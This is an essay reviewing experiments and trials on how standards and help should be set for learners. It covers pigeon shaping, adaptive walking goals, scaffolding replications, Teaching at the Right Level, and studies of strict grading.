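Controlled comparisons do not support making steps as small as possible, though trainers often advise small steps. In *Shaping the location of a pigeon's peck* (1980), Eckerman, Hienz and colleagues moved the rewarded place back and forth along a ten-inch strip. They varied the step size from half an inch to three inches, and the number of rewards before the next step from 25 to 400. Every step size worked, and larger steps moved the pecks further. Moving on after fewer rewards worked about as well as moving on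 after more. At 25 rewards per step, a six-inch move would take 300 rewards in half-inch steps but only 50 in three-inch steps. The experiment used only a few pigeons and tested no step larger than three inches, so it does not show where a step becomes too large.

Berardi and colleagues compared three schedules for tightening the criterion, all with the same starting and ending points. The circle in which clicks were rewarded shrank after each rewarded click, from a radius of 400 pixels to the target's 100 after ten such clicks. Each of the 54 students did 45 trials, 15 with each schedule, in random order. A trial ended after ten consecutive clicks inside the target or after 50 clicks in all.

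| How the circle shrank | Radius after 3 rewarded clicks | Radius after 5 | Average clicks per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickly at first, then slowly | 213 | 155 | 23.4 |
| At a constant rate | 310 | 250 | 25.5 |
| Slowly at first, then quickly | 377 | 345 | 27.3 |

Tightening early worked best, and the differences were too consistent to be chance. In an earlier computer simulation by some of the same researchers, early tightening also did best at first, but the constant rate later overtook it. The students knew they were looking for a hidden place, so a tone was a clue as well as a reward, and a tone from a small circle gave them more information about where the target was. Tightening early may have helped because it gave better clues. That benefit would not apply to a habit such as smoking, where people already know what the target is. The experiment also had no group that got tones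 only for the target itself, so it did not test whether shaping was necessary. In the simulation, every shaping schedule did better than no shaping.

In both experiments, the learners were capable of the target behaviour. A pigeon can peck anywhere on a ten-inch strip, and a student can click anywhere on a screen. The best behaviour was therefore also the best reachable behaviour, and the results concern only how to bring learners to it.

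### Learning without errors

A trainer can also keep the criterion fixed and make the task easier at first. In *Discrimination Learning With and Without "Errors"* (1963), Herbert Terrace taught pigeons to peck a key when it was red and leave it alone when it was green. For some birds he introduced green early in training, at first as a dark key that appeared only briefly. He then gradually made the key brighter and showed it for longer, until green differed from red only in colour. These birds hardly ever pecked at green. Birds that met the full green light from the start pecked at it far more, as did birds that first had long training with red alone. Introducing green both early and gradually worked best. The birds that made errors also became agitated when the green light came on.

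In this procedure, called *errorless learning*, a peck at green never earned food, so the standard was equally strict throughout and only the difficulty of the task changed. Terrace's result is therefore evidence for starting with easy tasks, but not evidence about whether to reward poor attempts at hard ones.

Later experiments gave less clear results. In *Reversal following Errorless Discrimination Learning* (1976), two of three pigeons trained by the early, gradual method learned without errors, while all three trained the ordinary way made errors. The experimenters then swapped the colours, so the birds had to peck at the one they had learned to leave alone. One of the gradually trained birds took much longer than the rest to adjust. A learner that has never tried the wrong act might be slow to try it when it becomes right, but a single bird is very little evidence for that. Later tests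 also cast doubt on Terrace's claim that green was neutral for the errorless birds, since most of them pecked less at green than at neighbouring colours.

### Daily goals for walkers

The best evidence from people comes from trials that used a percentile schedule to set walking goals for inactive adults. Each day a program ranked the person's last nine daily step counts and made the sixth lowest the next day's goal. By the schedule's formula, the person should reach that goal 40% of the time. Someone whose counts ranged from 1,250 to 10,103 might get a goal of 5,900. The comparison group had a fixed goal of 10,000 steps a day, a common health recommendation.

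*An Adaptive Physical Activity Intervention for Overweight Adults* (Adams, Sallis and colleagues, 2013) reports the first trial, which had 20 participants and lasted six months. After statistical adjustment, daily steps rose by 2,728 with adaptive goals and by 1,598 with the fixed goal. Both groups reached 10,000 steps on about 22.5% of days, so the adaptive goals seem to have added steps on ordinary days without making the most active days more frequent. The trial could not separate the effect of the goals from that of the rewards, because people with adaptive goals earned praise and a dollar each time they met one, whereas the others received monthly gift cards for uploading their data.

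The participants met 58% of their adaptive goals, well above the expected 40%, and one of them met 91%. Improvement explains part of this, but people also knew the goal in advance and could walk until they reached it. Because matching the goal was enough in this trial, a person who walked exactly 6,000 steps every day would get a goal of 6,000 every day and collect the reward indefinitely without improving. Platt's rule prevents this by requiring a response to beat the criterion.

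Adams, Hurley and colleagues (2017) tested goals and rewards separately in *Adaptive goal setting and financial incentives*, randomly assigning 96 adults to one of four combinations for 110 days. The goals were adaptive or fixed, and the money came either immediately for meeting a goal or monthly for taking part. Fixed goals produced a larger initial rise in daily steps (2,630 against 2,149), though this difference could have been due to chance. That gain then shrank by 18.3 steps each day, compared with 7.7 for adaptive goals. By the last day the adaptive group was walking 1,030 more steps than the fixed group, though about a third of that gap, some 340 steps, existed before the trial.

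The reward also mattered. The fixed goal combined with immediate money produced the largest average increase, 3,333 steps. A hard goal can evidently work well for months if people reach it often enough to be paid. These participants averaged more than 7,000 steps before they received any goal, so 10,000 was much closer for them than for the people in the 2013 trial, who started at around 5,000.

A trial of 512 adults, *Adaptive Goals and Reinforcement Timing to Increase Physical Activity in Adults* (2022), lasted a year and measured brisk activity instead of steps. The odds that a person did any brisk activity on a given day rose by a factor of 2.34 with adaptive goals and 1.66 with a fixed goal of 30 minutes. The number of minutes on active days depended mainly on when people were paid, rising by 16.5 with immediate payment and 9.9 with delayed payment. So adaptive goals mostly helped people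 do some activity rather than none. McEntee, Hurley and colleagues (2023), in *The moderating impact of neighborhood walkability on mHealth interventions*, found that adaptive goals helped most in neighbourhoods that were hard to walk in, where 30 minutes was presumably harder to reach.

I trust this trial most among the applied studies because of its size and length. It does not show whether a fixed goal set for each person at a level they could eventually sustain would have done better than either.

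### Collapse, fixation and accident

If a trainer raises the criterion beyond anything the learner does, all reward stops. The new act doesn't appear and the old one fades without reward, so the learner can end up doing less than before. The usual remedy is to go back to an earlier criterion. Trainers often describe this collapse, but it did not occur in the controlled comparisons, probably because their largest steps were still within the learners' range. The fixed-goal walkers came closest to it, losing 18.3 steps per day, or about 2,000 of their 2,630 extra steps over the 110 days.

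Animals differ in how large a step they can manage. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* describes training two nervous sheep, Fauna and Forrest. When the trainers first required a sheep to move towards them, Fauna did so on 90% of trials. Forrest occasionally followed, but on most trials in two of the three sessions he neither faced nor approached the trainer.

Moving too slowly also causes problems. The learner collects many rewards for an intermediate act, which can become a habit, much as the simulated bicycle rider settled into circling. Behaviorist Book Club, a website for practitioners, warns that very small steps also make progress slow, and that the learner may lose its appetite for the reward. Eckerman and colleagues' pigeons did not get stuck in this way, since they moved on about as readily after 400 rewards at one place as after 25. But the birds already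 knew how to peck and only had to do it at a different place on a strip. A habit is likely to be more of an obstacle when the learner has to give up the intermediate act to perform the final one.

Suppose a pupil types 35 words a minute with two fingers and could reach 70 with all ten, but would manage only 15 in the first week of trying. A percentile schedule based on speed would reward each small gain in two-finger typing but no early attempt at touch typing. Raising the criterion faster would not help, because the first attempts would fall even further short of it. The teacher would have to score something else, such as finger position, and would do so only if she expected this pupil to get past the slow stage. The reachable standard requires this kind of forecast, which the pupil's recent speeds do not provide.

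A reward can also strengthen an act the trainer never meant to encourage. If a rat touches the lever and turns away just before the water arrives, the water rewards turning away too. In 1948 Skinner gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals, whatever they did. Six of his eight birds developed odd routines, such as turning in circles or thrusting their heads into a corner, and Skinner argued that each bird was repeating what it had happened to be doing when food came. In 1971 John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment with closer records and found that most of their birds came to peck as feeding time approached. Accidental rewards should have produced a different habit in each bird, so much of what Skinner saw was probably normal behaviour for pigeons expecting food.

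Free food did not produce useful habits in the sheep either. For ten sessions their trainers offered treats every 15 seconds, whatever the sheep did, and both animals mostly moved away. Accidental habits remain a risk whenever a trainer's timing is poor, but the shaping experiments give little evidence of how common they are, because equipment that records only where a peck lands misses the bird's other behaviour, and trainers who work by eye seldom write it down.

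## The zone of proximal development in tutoring experiments and school trials

Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist who died in 1934, proposed that what a child can do with help predicts what the child will soon do alone. Suppose two ten-year-olds can each solve problems at the level of a typical eight-year-old when working alone, so they get the same score on an ordinary test. An examiner then asks leading questions or shows them how to start. With this help, one child solves problems meant for twelve-year-olds, while the other gets no further than problems for nine-year-olds. Vygotsky called the gap between what a child can do alone and what the child can do with help the *zone of proximal development*. The gap is four years for the first child and one year for the second.

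### What help reveals about a child

In *The Why?*, a lecture first given in 2002, the psychologist David Wood (2021) describes a girl and a boy of about six who had to decide whether they had enough money for an eraser. The boy counted a ten-pence coin as one and concluded that they couldn't afford the eraser. The girl counted on from ten, explained why, and then let him try. The next day he solved a range of similar problems on his own. Wood had chosen the children because they were on the verge of this discovery, so the case illustrates the idea but doesn't show how common such quick progress is.

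Psychologists have since used this principle in *dynamic assessment*, where the examiner helps the child during the test and records how the child responds. *The Predictive Validity of Dynamic Assessment* (Caffrey, Fuchs and Fuchs, 2008) reviewed 24 studies and found that these tests predicted later achievement about as well as ordinary tests. They predicted better for pupils with disabilities, and when the examiner gave every child the same help instead of fitting it to the child's answers. Judging what a pupil can reach next by what they can do with help can therefore improve predictions for some pupils, but not dramatically.

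Many teachers now use Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development" to mean tasks of medium difficulty. But difficulty depends on how often a child succeeds alone. Two children who always fail a problem on their own find it equally difficult, but one may solve it after a single hint while the other is still lost after ten.

Seth Chaiklin (2003), in *The Zone of Proximal Development in Vygotsky's Analysis of Learning and Instruction*, objects more fundamentally to the popular reading. He argues that Vygotsky was writing about how a child's general mental abilities develop from one age to the next, not about learning a particular skill. On this view it makes little sense to speak of a pupil's zone for touch typing. Chaiklin is supported by a passage in New Learning Online's *Vygotsky on the Zone of Proximal Development*, where Vygotsky argues that when a child first masters the four operations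 of arithmetic, the development that matters has only just begun, because the new skill becomes the basis for more complex thinking. Chaiklin suggests that people who mean help with a specific task should use another term, such as assisted instruction or scaffolding.

Nearly all the experiments measure whether pupils learned a particular skill, so they test the popular idea of matched teaching and leave Vygotsky's theory of development largely untested.

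### More help after failure, less after success

Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross introduced the term *scaffolding* in *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving* (1976). They watched a tutor help thirty children aged three to five build a pyramid from interlocking wooden blocks. According to *Permanent Scaffolding of Social Expertise*, the tutor let each child set the pace as far as possible and stepped in only at certain points. Wood and his colleagues wrote that a tutor gets the child interested, simplifies the task, keeps the child on it, points out what matters, limits frustration and demonstrates. The study described tutoring but had no comparison group to test its effect.

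*An Experimental Evaluation of Four Face-to-Face Teaching Strategies* (Wood, Wood and Middleton, 1978) turned part of this description into a rule. It ranked help by how much control the tutor takes, from general encouragement, through specific instructions and pointing to the right block, to putting the blocks together while the child watches. The tutor moves up a level when the child fails and down a level when the child succeeds. Suppose a tutor says "Try to make the next layer" and the child picks up a block that doesn't fit. The tutor says "You need a bigger one", and if that fails too, points to the right block. Once the child fits it, the tutor gives less help with the next one. This help is *contingent* because each step depends on how the child did after the last.

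Under the rule, the tutor adjusts the help but does not change the standard. A block that does not fit counts as a failure, however much help the child has had. Trainers who use shaping relax the standard instead.

Wood, Wood and Middleton compared contingent help with three fixed styles: demonstrating everything, giving only verbal instructions, and alternating between demonstrations and vague encouragement. Children who had received contingent help did far better when they later tried to build the pyramid alone, and the experiment became a foundation of teacher training. But it had only 32 children, eight in each group. According to Hendrick's *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, the differences between groups ranged from 3.25 to 5.69 standard deviations. Even the smallest would put the average child in the contingent group ahead of more than 99.9% of the comparison group. Very few teaching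 methods have effects close to that size.

In *What it takes to tutor*, Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger, preregistered replication. They randomly assigned 285 three-year-olds to the same four kinds of instruction. Contingent help did not improve the children's later independent performance in outcome, efficiency or autonomy. With about 70 children in each group instead of eight, chance differences between groups would be only a third as large as in the original, so the study would have detected an effect of the size first reported.

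Poor tutoring is unlikely to explain the different result. Tutors in the new study followed their instructions 68.9% of the time, compared with 70% in 1978. Hendrick reports that the three other groups also performed much like their counterparts in the original. Only the eight children who received contingent help in 1978 stood out, making far more attempts than the children in the new study. They may have been keener to begin with, since random assignment can't reliably balance groups of eight.

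Smit suggested to Hendrick that some of the children could not pay attention long enough to benefit, since the older three-year-olds in a pilot did much better than the younger ones. Wood wrote to Smit that young children's surroundings have changed a great deal since the 1970s. Neither explanation has much direct evidence yet. Still, the children's age and the use of a single task limit the conclusion. All four groups also received instruction, so the experiment shows that this rule for adjusting help was no better than simpler ones, not that help is useless. Smit likewise says in Utrecht University's *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research* that scaffolding works less well than people believed, not that it never works.

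The tutor must also judge when to step in, which is difficult even with the rule. Wood's lecture lists restraint among the hardest parts of tutoring, because a tutor who sees a child struggling wants to take over. A child who pauses may be stuck or may be about to find the answer. A tutor who counts every pause as a failure will give too much help, even while following the rule exactly.

### Contingent help in a classroom

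A teacher with 25 pupils also has to take time away from the others to find out what one group understands. *The effects of scaffolding in the classroom* (van de Pol, Volman and colleagues, 2015) studied 30 Dutch teachers and 768 pupils aged 12 to 15 during a five-lesson project on the European Union. Seventeen of the teachers learned to check what pupils understood before helping them, and reviewed videos of their own lessons with a researcher.

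The researchers scored short exchanges. In one of their examples, a teacher asks what "internal market" means and a pupil answers that it has to do with the market on Sunday. The teacher's reply counts as contingent if it gives more help after this failure, such as by asking the pupil to relate the phrase to the European Union and trade, but not if the teacher just says "Okay, please continue working".

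The training raised the teachers' share of contingent exchanges from between 43% and 50% to between 80% and 87% (the paper gives two sets of figures), while the other teachers' share stayed below half. But the trained teachers also spent longer with each group, so groups worked alone for more than nine minutes between visits, up from five. In the other classes the wait stayed at about four minutes.

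More contingent teaching did not lead to significantly larger gains on either of two tests. One was a 17-question multiple-choice test, and the other asked pupils to pick the odd concept out of three and explain why. The estimated effects were slightly positive, at 0.06 and 0.09 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in contingency.

van de Pol and colleagues then looked at whether the effect depended on how long groups worked alone. On the multiple-choice test it did, but only after they adjusted for how much effort pupils said they had made. Where groups worked alone for longer than average (by one standard deviation), their estimates imply that more contingent help raised the gain by 0.35. Where groups worked alone for less time than average by the same amount, it lowered the gain by 0.09. This makes some sense, since a pupil who must manage alone for ten minutes needs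 to have understood the last explanation, while a pupil whose teacher returns in three can ask again.

That conditional result is weak evidence. It appeared on only one of the two tests and was only just significant (p = 0.04). Adjusting for effort is also risky because the teaching may have changed how much effort pupils made. Schools were assigned to the two groups alternately, in the order they signed up. The main analysis compared classes by how contingent the teaching turned out to be, and other qualities of the teacher could influence that. The clearest benefit was that pupils liked contingent help more.

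Reviews of scaffolding report more favourable results, mostly because they cover a broader question. Belland, Walker and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education*, combined 144 experiments on software that helps students with open-ended problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The average benefit was 0.46 standard deviations, but it did not depend on whether the software adjusted the amount of help as students worked, or on the rule it used to do so. *Effects of regulated learning scaffolding on regulation strategies and academic performance*, a meta-analysis of tools that help students plan and monitor their own work, also reports benefits. The most effective tools for academic performance were scripts, which set out steps for students to follow.

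Single experiments can also support scaffolding without testing the contingent rule. In *Enhanced word learning and neural synchrony during children's storytelling*, children learned new words better when an instructor involved them in the story than when they only listened, even though the listeners heard each name more often (about 19 times instead of 11 or 12). The involved children had to think about the words, and that alone may explain why they learned more. The evidence for giving learners help is therefore much stronger than the evidence for adjusting that help after every success and failure.

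### Curricula that move faster than pupils

A teacher can also match the level of the lesson to the pupil, and the case for doing so is strongest where the official lesson is far above what most pupils can follow. In *The Negative Consequences of Overambitious Curricula in Developing Countries* (2012), Lant Pritchett and Amanda Beatty examined data from South Asia and Africa and found that most pupils spent years in school without progress on basic skills. They blame curricula that move much faster than pupils learn. In their model, a pupil learns from a lesson only if it is close enough to what she already knows.

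A simple example with invented numbers shows how this can lead a pupil to learn more from a slower curriculum. Suppose she learns 0.8 of a year's material from each year of lessons, provided that the lessons start no more than one year ahead of her. The curriculum advances by a full year's material each year, so she falls another 0.2 years behind annually. In the seventh year the lessons start 1.2 years ahead of her and she stops learning, having learned 4.8 years' worth of material. If the curriculum advanced by only 0.8 of a year's material annually, she would keep up and learn 8 years' worth in ten years, so she learns 40% less from the faster curriculum.

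A trial of free textbooks in rural Kenya fits the model well. In *Many Children Left Behind?*, Glewwe, Kremer and Moulin (2009) found that official textbooks did not raise average test scores. Pupils who were already strong gained, but many of the others could not read the books, which were in English, most pupils' third language. The trial does not show how much pupils would gain from easier lessons, but several large trials have tested this directly.

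### Trials of teaching matched to level

In *Remedying Education*, Banerjee, Cole and colleagues (2007) evaluated a programme run by Pratham, an Indian education charity, in about 200 schools in Vadodara and Mumbai. Schools picked out pupils in the third and fourth grades who were behind in basic reading and arithmetic. A young woman from the community taught them in groups of 15 to 20 for two hours of the school day, while the rest of the class stayed with the regular teacher.

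On tests of basic skills in language and mathematics, the average score of all pupils in the participating schools rose by 0.14 standard deviations in the first year and 0.28 in the second. The second figure would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 61st percentile. Nearly all of the gain went to the pupils who left the classroom, whose scores rose by about 0.6 standard deviations. Their classmates did not measurably benefit, even though their class was now smaller and had fewer struggling pupils. A year after the programme ended, the gain among the targeted pupils had faded to about 0.10.

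Pratham developed this into *Teaching at the Right Level*. Teachers or volunteers give each child a short oral test, for example of whether the child can read letters, words, a paragraph or a story. They then group children by result instead of by age, teach each group at its current level, and move children up as they progress. *Mainstreaming an Effective Intervention* (Banerjee, Banerji and colleagues, 2016) reports attempts to bring the method into government schools in four Indian states. In Bihar and Uttarakhand, teachers attended the training but mostly went on teaching as before. In Haryana, where teachers had a dedicated hour for the method and officials who supported them, language scores rose by 0.15 standard deviations. In Uttar Pradesh, Pratham's own staff and volunteers ran intensive camps during school hours, and scores rose by 0.70 standard deviations.

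In *Implementation Matters*, Angrist and Meager (2023) combined trials from five settings and found that how fully schools carried out the method and whether teachers or volunteers delivered it explained most of this variation. Pupils who received the teaching gained 0.42 standard deviations on average. This is good evidence that the method can work in different places, but a government choosing a policy also needs to count the schools where teachers do not adopt it.

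In *Peer Effects, Teacher Incentives, and the Impact of Tracking*, Duflo, Dupas and Kremer (2011) studied *tracking*, the grouping of pupils by achievement within a school, in 121 Kenyan primary schools that had received money for a second first-grade teacher. In about half the schools, chosen at random, they put the stronger half of the pupils in one class and the weaker half in the other. The remaining schools divided pupils at random. After 18 months, pupils in the tracking schools scored 0.14 standard deviations higher, or about 0.18 after adjustment for differences at the start, and the gain was still there a year after the programme ended.

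The results of pupils near the median help explain why. Pupils just below the median were placed near the top of the weaker class, and those just above it near the bottom of the stronger class. The two groups had nearly the same starting scores and ended up with similar results, despite having very different classmates. Stronger classmates did help in the schools that divided pupils at random, so Duflo and colleagues infer that something in the weaker class offset the loss of strong classmates, most plausibly lessons closer to those pupils' level. Teachers in the tracking schools were also more often in class and teaching, so part of the gain probably came from more teaching.

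Software can match exercises to each pupil's level. *Disrupting Education?* (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, 2019) studied after-school centres in Delhi that used Mindspark, a program that tests pupils, chooses exercises at the level they have reached, and adjusts as they answer. The average sixth-grader in the study was about two and a half grades behind in mathematics. A lottery offered free places to about half of the 619 pupils, most of whom were in grades six to nine. Each visit included 45 minutes with the program and 45 minutes of small-group teaching. After four and a half months, the lottery winners scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than the losers in mathematics and 0.23 higher in Hindi, on tests that the researchers designed to cover a wide range of levels. The weakest third of the pupils who lost the lottery made no measurable progress in mathematics.

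These trials changed several things at once, so their effects do not measure the value of matching alone.

| Trial | What changed besides the level of teaching | Gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Remedial teaching, Vadodara and Mumbai | Teacher, group size | 0.28 in the second year |
| Teaching at the Right Level, Haryana | Grouping, a dedicated hour, support for teachers | 0.15 in language |
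| Teaching at the Right Level, Uttar Pradesh | Grouping, instructors, concentrated sessions | 0.70 in language |
| Tracking, Kenya | Classmates, teachers' attendance | 0.14 |
| Mindspark centres, Delhi | Software, small groups, up to 90 extra minutes a day | 0.37 in mathematics, 0.23 in Hindi |

The extra time in Delhi is a particular concern, because any decent after-school teaching might have helped. Features of tutoring unrelated to matching also tend to improve its results. NSSA, a Stanford programme that studies tutoring, reviewed research published since 2021 and found the largest gains where sessions were frequent, each tutor had few pupils, and pupils kept the same tutor for a long time.

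De Barros and Ganimian (2021) came closest to isolating the effect of exercise level in *Which Students Benefit from Personalized Learning?* About 1,500 pupils in 15 schools in Rajasthan used the same mathematics software for the same time. The program gave some pupils exercises that fitted their level and the rest exercises for their official grade. The two groups learned about the same amount on average, but pupils who started out weak gained roughly a fifth of a standard deviation more when the exercises fitted their level. Pritchett and Beatty's model predicts this pattern, since matching should matter only for pupils whom the ordinary lesson leaves behind. The result also suggests that matching accounts for only part of the large gains in Delhi.

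As in Terrace's errorless learning, these programmes made the tasks easier without aiming to relax the standard. A child in the word-reading group gets easier texts than one in the story-reading group, but a misread word still counts as an error.

### Whether matched teaching lowers expectations

Teachers' expectations can affect learning, but usually not by much. This weakens the common objection that pupils given easier lessons will never catch up because the low expectations behind those lessons are self-fulfilling. Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson, in *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), told teachers at a Californian primary school that a test had identified about a fifth of their pupils as likely to make sudden progress. The researchers had picked the names at random. In the first two grades, the named pupils later gained more on an intelligence test than their classmates did, but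 in the higher grades there was little difference. Jussim and Harber (2005), in *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, reviewed the next 35 years of research and concluded that such effects are real but typically small, and tend to fade instead of building up. They may be larger for pupils from stigmatised groups, whom schools often place in low tracks.

The Kenyan trial is more direct evidence. Pupils in the weaker classes and their teachers knew which class they were in, yet these pupils gained about as much from tracking as pupils in the stronger classes. However, the researchers assigned teachers to the two classes at random, so the result may not hold in the many school systems that give weaker classes to less experienced teachers. Pupils also spent only 18 months in separate classes, which is too short to show what happens to those who stay in a low track until they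 leave school.

The Delhi results give the objection more support. In mathematics, lottery winners improved on questions below their official grade but not on questions at it, and their marks in the school's own mathematics exams did not rise significantly. This is unsurprising, because the program had mostly given them work from earlier grades. A ninth-grader who advances from fourth-grade to fifth-grade arithmetic in a few months has made substantial progress, but would show no gain if graded against what pupils of that age should know. The trial was too short to show whether such pupils would eventually reach grade level or remain several years behind.

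Giving everyone the harder course can do harm. In 2002, schools in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, began moving many more pupils into algebra a year early. Among pupils with middling results, the share taking algebra in eighth grade rose from half to 85%, then fell back within a few years. *The Aftermath of Accelerating Algebra* (Clotfelter, Ladd and Vigdor, 2015) used this rise and fall to estimate the policy's effect. Pupils moved ahead by the policy scored significantly lower in algebra and were no more likely, or even less likely, to pass the next mathematics courses on time.

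From 2003, Chicago ninth-graders who had scored below the national median in mathematics still took algebra, but for two periods a day instead of one. *Intensive Math Instruction and Educational Attainment* (Cortes, Goodman and Nomi, 2015) compared pupils just below the cut-off with pupils just above it. The extra period raised later test scores, and more of the pupils graduated from high school and went to college. The policy also changed who sat in each class and how teachers taught, so the extra time may not explain all of the gains. But these pupils were close to the national median, so algebra was a reachable next step for them, as ninth-grade mathematics was not for a pupil in Delhi who was still learning fourth-grade arithmetic.

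## Studies of strict grades and distant goals

The best human evidence for a standard above the learner's present level comes from studies of whether pupils learn more from strict graders. These studies judge strictness by comparing grades with exam scores. In *Great Expectations*, Gershenson (2020) imagines two teachers whose B pupils average 80 and 90 points on the same state exam. The second teacher seems to demand more for the same grade.

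### Telling strictness from ability

Strict teachers may have stronger pupils, so Figlio and Lucas (2004), in *High Grading Standards Improve Student Performance*, followed the same pupils from one teacher to the next. They had records for almost every third-, fourth- and fifth-grader in Alachua County, Florida, over four school years. They measured a teacher's strictness by comparing the grades the teacher gave with the pupils' results on the state exam, whose five levels correspond to the letter grades, and used a different test to measure learning.

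Moving from a lenient teacher to a strict one was associated with more than half a year's extra progress in reading and mathematics. Average and strong pupils clearly benefited, as did weaker pupils down to 0.8 standard deviations below average in reading and 0.9 in mathematics. The estimated effect was negative for fewer than 1% of pupils, and never significantly so.

The size of the benefit depended on a pupil's classmates. For a pupil half a standard deviation below average, a teacher one standard deviation stricter added nearly a third of a year's progress in a strong class but only 0.07 of a year in a weak one. For a pupil 1.5 standard deviations above average in reading, the benefit was larger in a weak class (0.71 of a year) than in a strong one (0.18). Figlio and Lucas point out that the spread of grades is similar in every class. A strong pupil in a weak class can therefore get an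 A from a lenient teacher without much work, while a weak pupil in a strong class is always close to a bad grade. If they are right, strictness helps most when it makes a pupil unsure of getting a grade that is still within reach.

Some of the help came from parents. Figlio and Lucas surveyed parents who had one child in fourth grade and another in fifth. They estimated that these parents spent 60% more time on homework with the child whose teacher was strict, although strict teachers assigned only about 10% more homework.

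The study mostly compares very lenient teachers with less lenient ones. Only 9% of the pupils with the highest grades reached the top level of the state exam, and only half reached at least the second level. The study therefore cannot show what happens when a standard is out of a pupil's reach.

Gershenson studied about 350,000 pupils who took algebra in North Carolina between 2006 and 2016. He rated each teacher's strictness by the average exam score of that teacher's B pupils in other years. He then compared pupils in the same school, grade and year, adjusting for their earlier scores. Pupils of the strictest quarter of teachers scored 0.17 standard deviations higher in algebra than pupils of the most lenient quarter. They were still 0.07 ahead in geometry a year later and 0.09 ahead in second-year algebra. In *Making the Grade* (2022), Gershenson, Holt and Tyner refined the analysis and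 found similar gains for weak and strong pupils, along with slightly fewer unexcused absences.

Under this measure, good teaching can look like strict grading. Suppose two teachers both give a B to the middle third of the class, but one of them explains algebra better. Her B pupils will score higher on the exam, so she will be classed as strict. There is a hint of this in the data of Gershenson and colleagues, where the "strictest" quarter of teachers gave higher grades on average than the most lenient quarter (82 against 77), and their pupils had started well ahead.

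Denning, Nesbit and colleagues (2026), in *Easy A's, Less Pay*, rebuilt the measures from both earlier studies with data from Los Angeles and Maryland. The rebuilt measures correlated at 0.76 and 0.67 with how much a teacher raises test scores in general, slightly more strongly than with a more direct measure of lenient grading. They also partly reflected how well pupils had done before they had that teacher. The estimates of half a year in Florida and 0.17 in North Carolina therefore probably overstate the effect of strictness itself.

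### Lenient grades and lenient passes

Denning and colleagues reversed the calculation, predicting each pupil's grade from test scores that year and the year before, earlier grades, absences and other facts. They measured a teacher's leniency as the average difference between the grades the teacher gave and the predicted grades. If a pupil's predicted grade is 2.3 on the four-point scale and the teacher gives a 3.0, that pupil contributes 0.7 to the average. They estimated each teacher's leniency from other years' classes and controlled for how much the teacher improved test scores and behaviour.

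Their second measure is how readily a teacher passes pupils who would otherwise fail. Both measures cover mathematics and English teachers. The table shows the effect of one year with teachers who are one standard deviation more lenient.

| Outcome | Higher grades in general | More passes |
|---|---|---|
| Next year's mathematics score, Los Angeles | −0.024 standard deviations | No effect |
| Finishing high school within five years, Los Angeles | −0.8 percentage points | +0.5 |
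| Finishing high school within five years, Maryland | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Taking the SAT, a college entrance test, in both places | −0.5 | No effect |
| Enrolling in college the year after high school, Maryland | −0.6 | No effect |
| Yearly earnings in the first six years, Maryland | $56 to $145 lower | Slightly higher for three years |

These effects are small for any one pupil, but a high-school teacher in Maryland has about 90 pupils a year. Denning and colleagues estimate that a teacher who is one standard deviation more lenient with grades reduces the combined lifetime earnings of each year's pupils by $213,872, or roughly $2,300 per pupil. They assume that the percentage loss in the first six years after high school lasts for a whole career.

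General leniency in grading lowered later test scores about as much for weak pupils as for strong ones. Lenient passing mainly helped pupils with below-average grades, who were less likely to repeat a year and more likely to graduate, but it also shifted some pupils from four-year to two-year colleges. A pupil who fails a required course gets no credit for it and may eventually leave school, so a pass mark beyond a pupil's reach can end their learning.

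The results favour teachers who are demanding about good grades but rarely fail anyone, but such teachers may be uncommon. In Los Angeles, leniency in giving good grades and leniency in passing students had a correlation of 0.86, so the estimates for this combination depend heavily on the statistical model.

A cleaner comparison comes from the US Naval Academy, which assigns new students to instructors more or less at random. In some courses a committee marks the final exam while the instructor decides the course grade, so researchers can tell good teaching from generous grading. In *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom*, Insler, McQuoid and colleagues (2021) found that students of easy graders did considerably worse in the next course in the subject. They suggest that easy grades had misled students about how hard the subject was and how much they needed to study.

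North Carolina made grading more lenient across its whole school system by lowering the score for an A from 93 to 90 (Alegria, 2024). Bowden, Rodriguez and Weingarten found in *The Unintended Consequences of Academic Leniency* that grades rose but achievement did not. Strong pupils got all of the gain in grades. Weak pupils missed more school, and the gap between the two groups on a college entrance test widened.

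Strict grading can also harm some pupils. Betts and Grogger (2003), in *The Impact of Grading Standards on Student Achievement*, compared schools rather than teachers. Higher standards raised test scores at every level, especially near the top, but fewer Black and Hispanic pupils graduated. A study of exam results alone can miss this kind of harm, because pupils who have left school don't take the exam.

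### Near and distant goals in subtraction

In an experiment with forty children aged seven to ten, a distant goal had no measurable benefit. Bandura and Schunk (1981), in *Cultivating Competence, Self-Efficacy, and Intrinsic Interest Through Proximal Self-Motivation*, chose children who were very weak at arithmetic and disliked it. On a test of 25 subtraction problems, a third of the children solved none and another third solved one.

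Bandura and Schunk randomly divided the children into four groups of ten. Three groups could work through 42 pages of subtraction exercises by themselves, in seven half-hour sessions. Bandura and Schunk suggested a goal of six pages per session to one of these groups, and a goal of all 42 pages by the end of the last session to another. They told the third group only to do as many pages as possible. The fourth group got no exercises. All the children took tests after the fourth session.

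| | Near goal | Distant goal | No goal | No exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the exercises completed | 74% | 55% | 53% | – |
| Minutes per set of exercises | 21 | 29 | 30 | – |
| Change in time spent on hard test problems | +90% | +22% | +39% | −27% |
| Accuracy in judging which problems they could solve | 80% | 54% | 51% | 60% |
| Share who later chose to do more subtraction | 90% | About 40% | About 40% | About 40% |

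On the subtraction test, the near-goal children did significantly better than every other group. The distant-goal children did no better than those without a goal, though both groups easily beat the children without exercises, who went from solving 5% of the problems to solving 8%. The ranking was the same whether the scorers gave partial credit for the right method or accepted only perfect answers.

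Both goals required the same work, since six pages in each of seven sessions makes 42 pages, but the near goal let a child tell sooner whether she was keeping up. After four sessions the children with the distant goal had done about 23 pages, just short of the 24 needed to stay on schedule, while those with the near goal had done 31. Bandura and Schunk note that people with a distant goal often split it into daily portions themselves. These children could not, because they had not yet learned to divide. A distant goal may be more useful to a learner who can plan.

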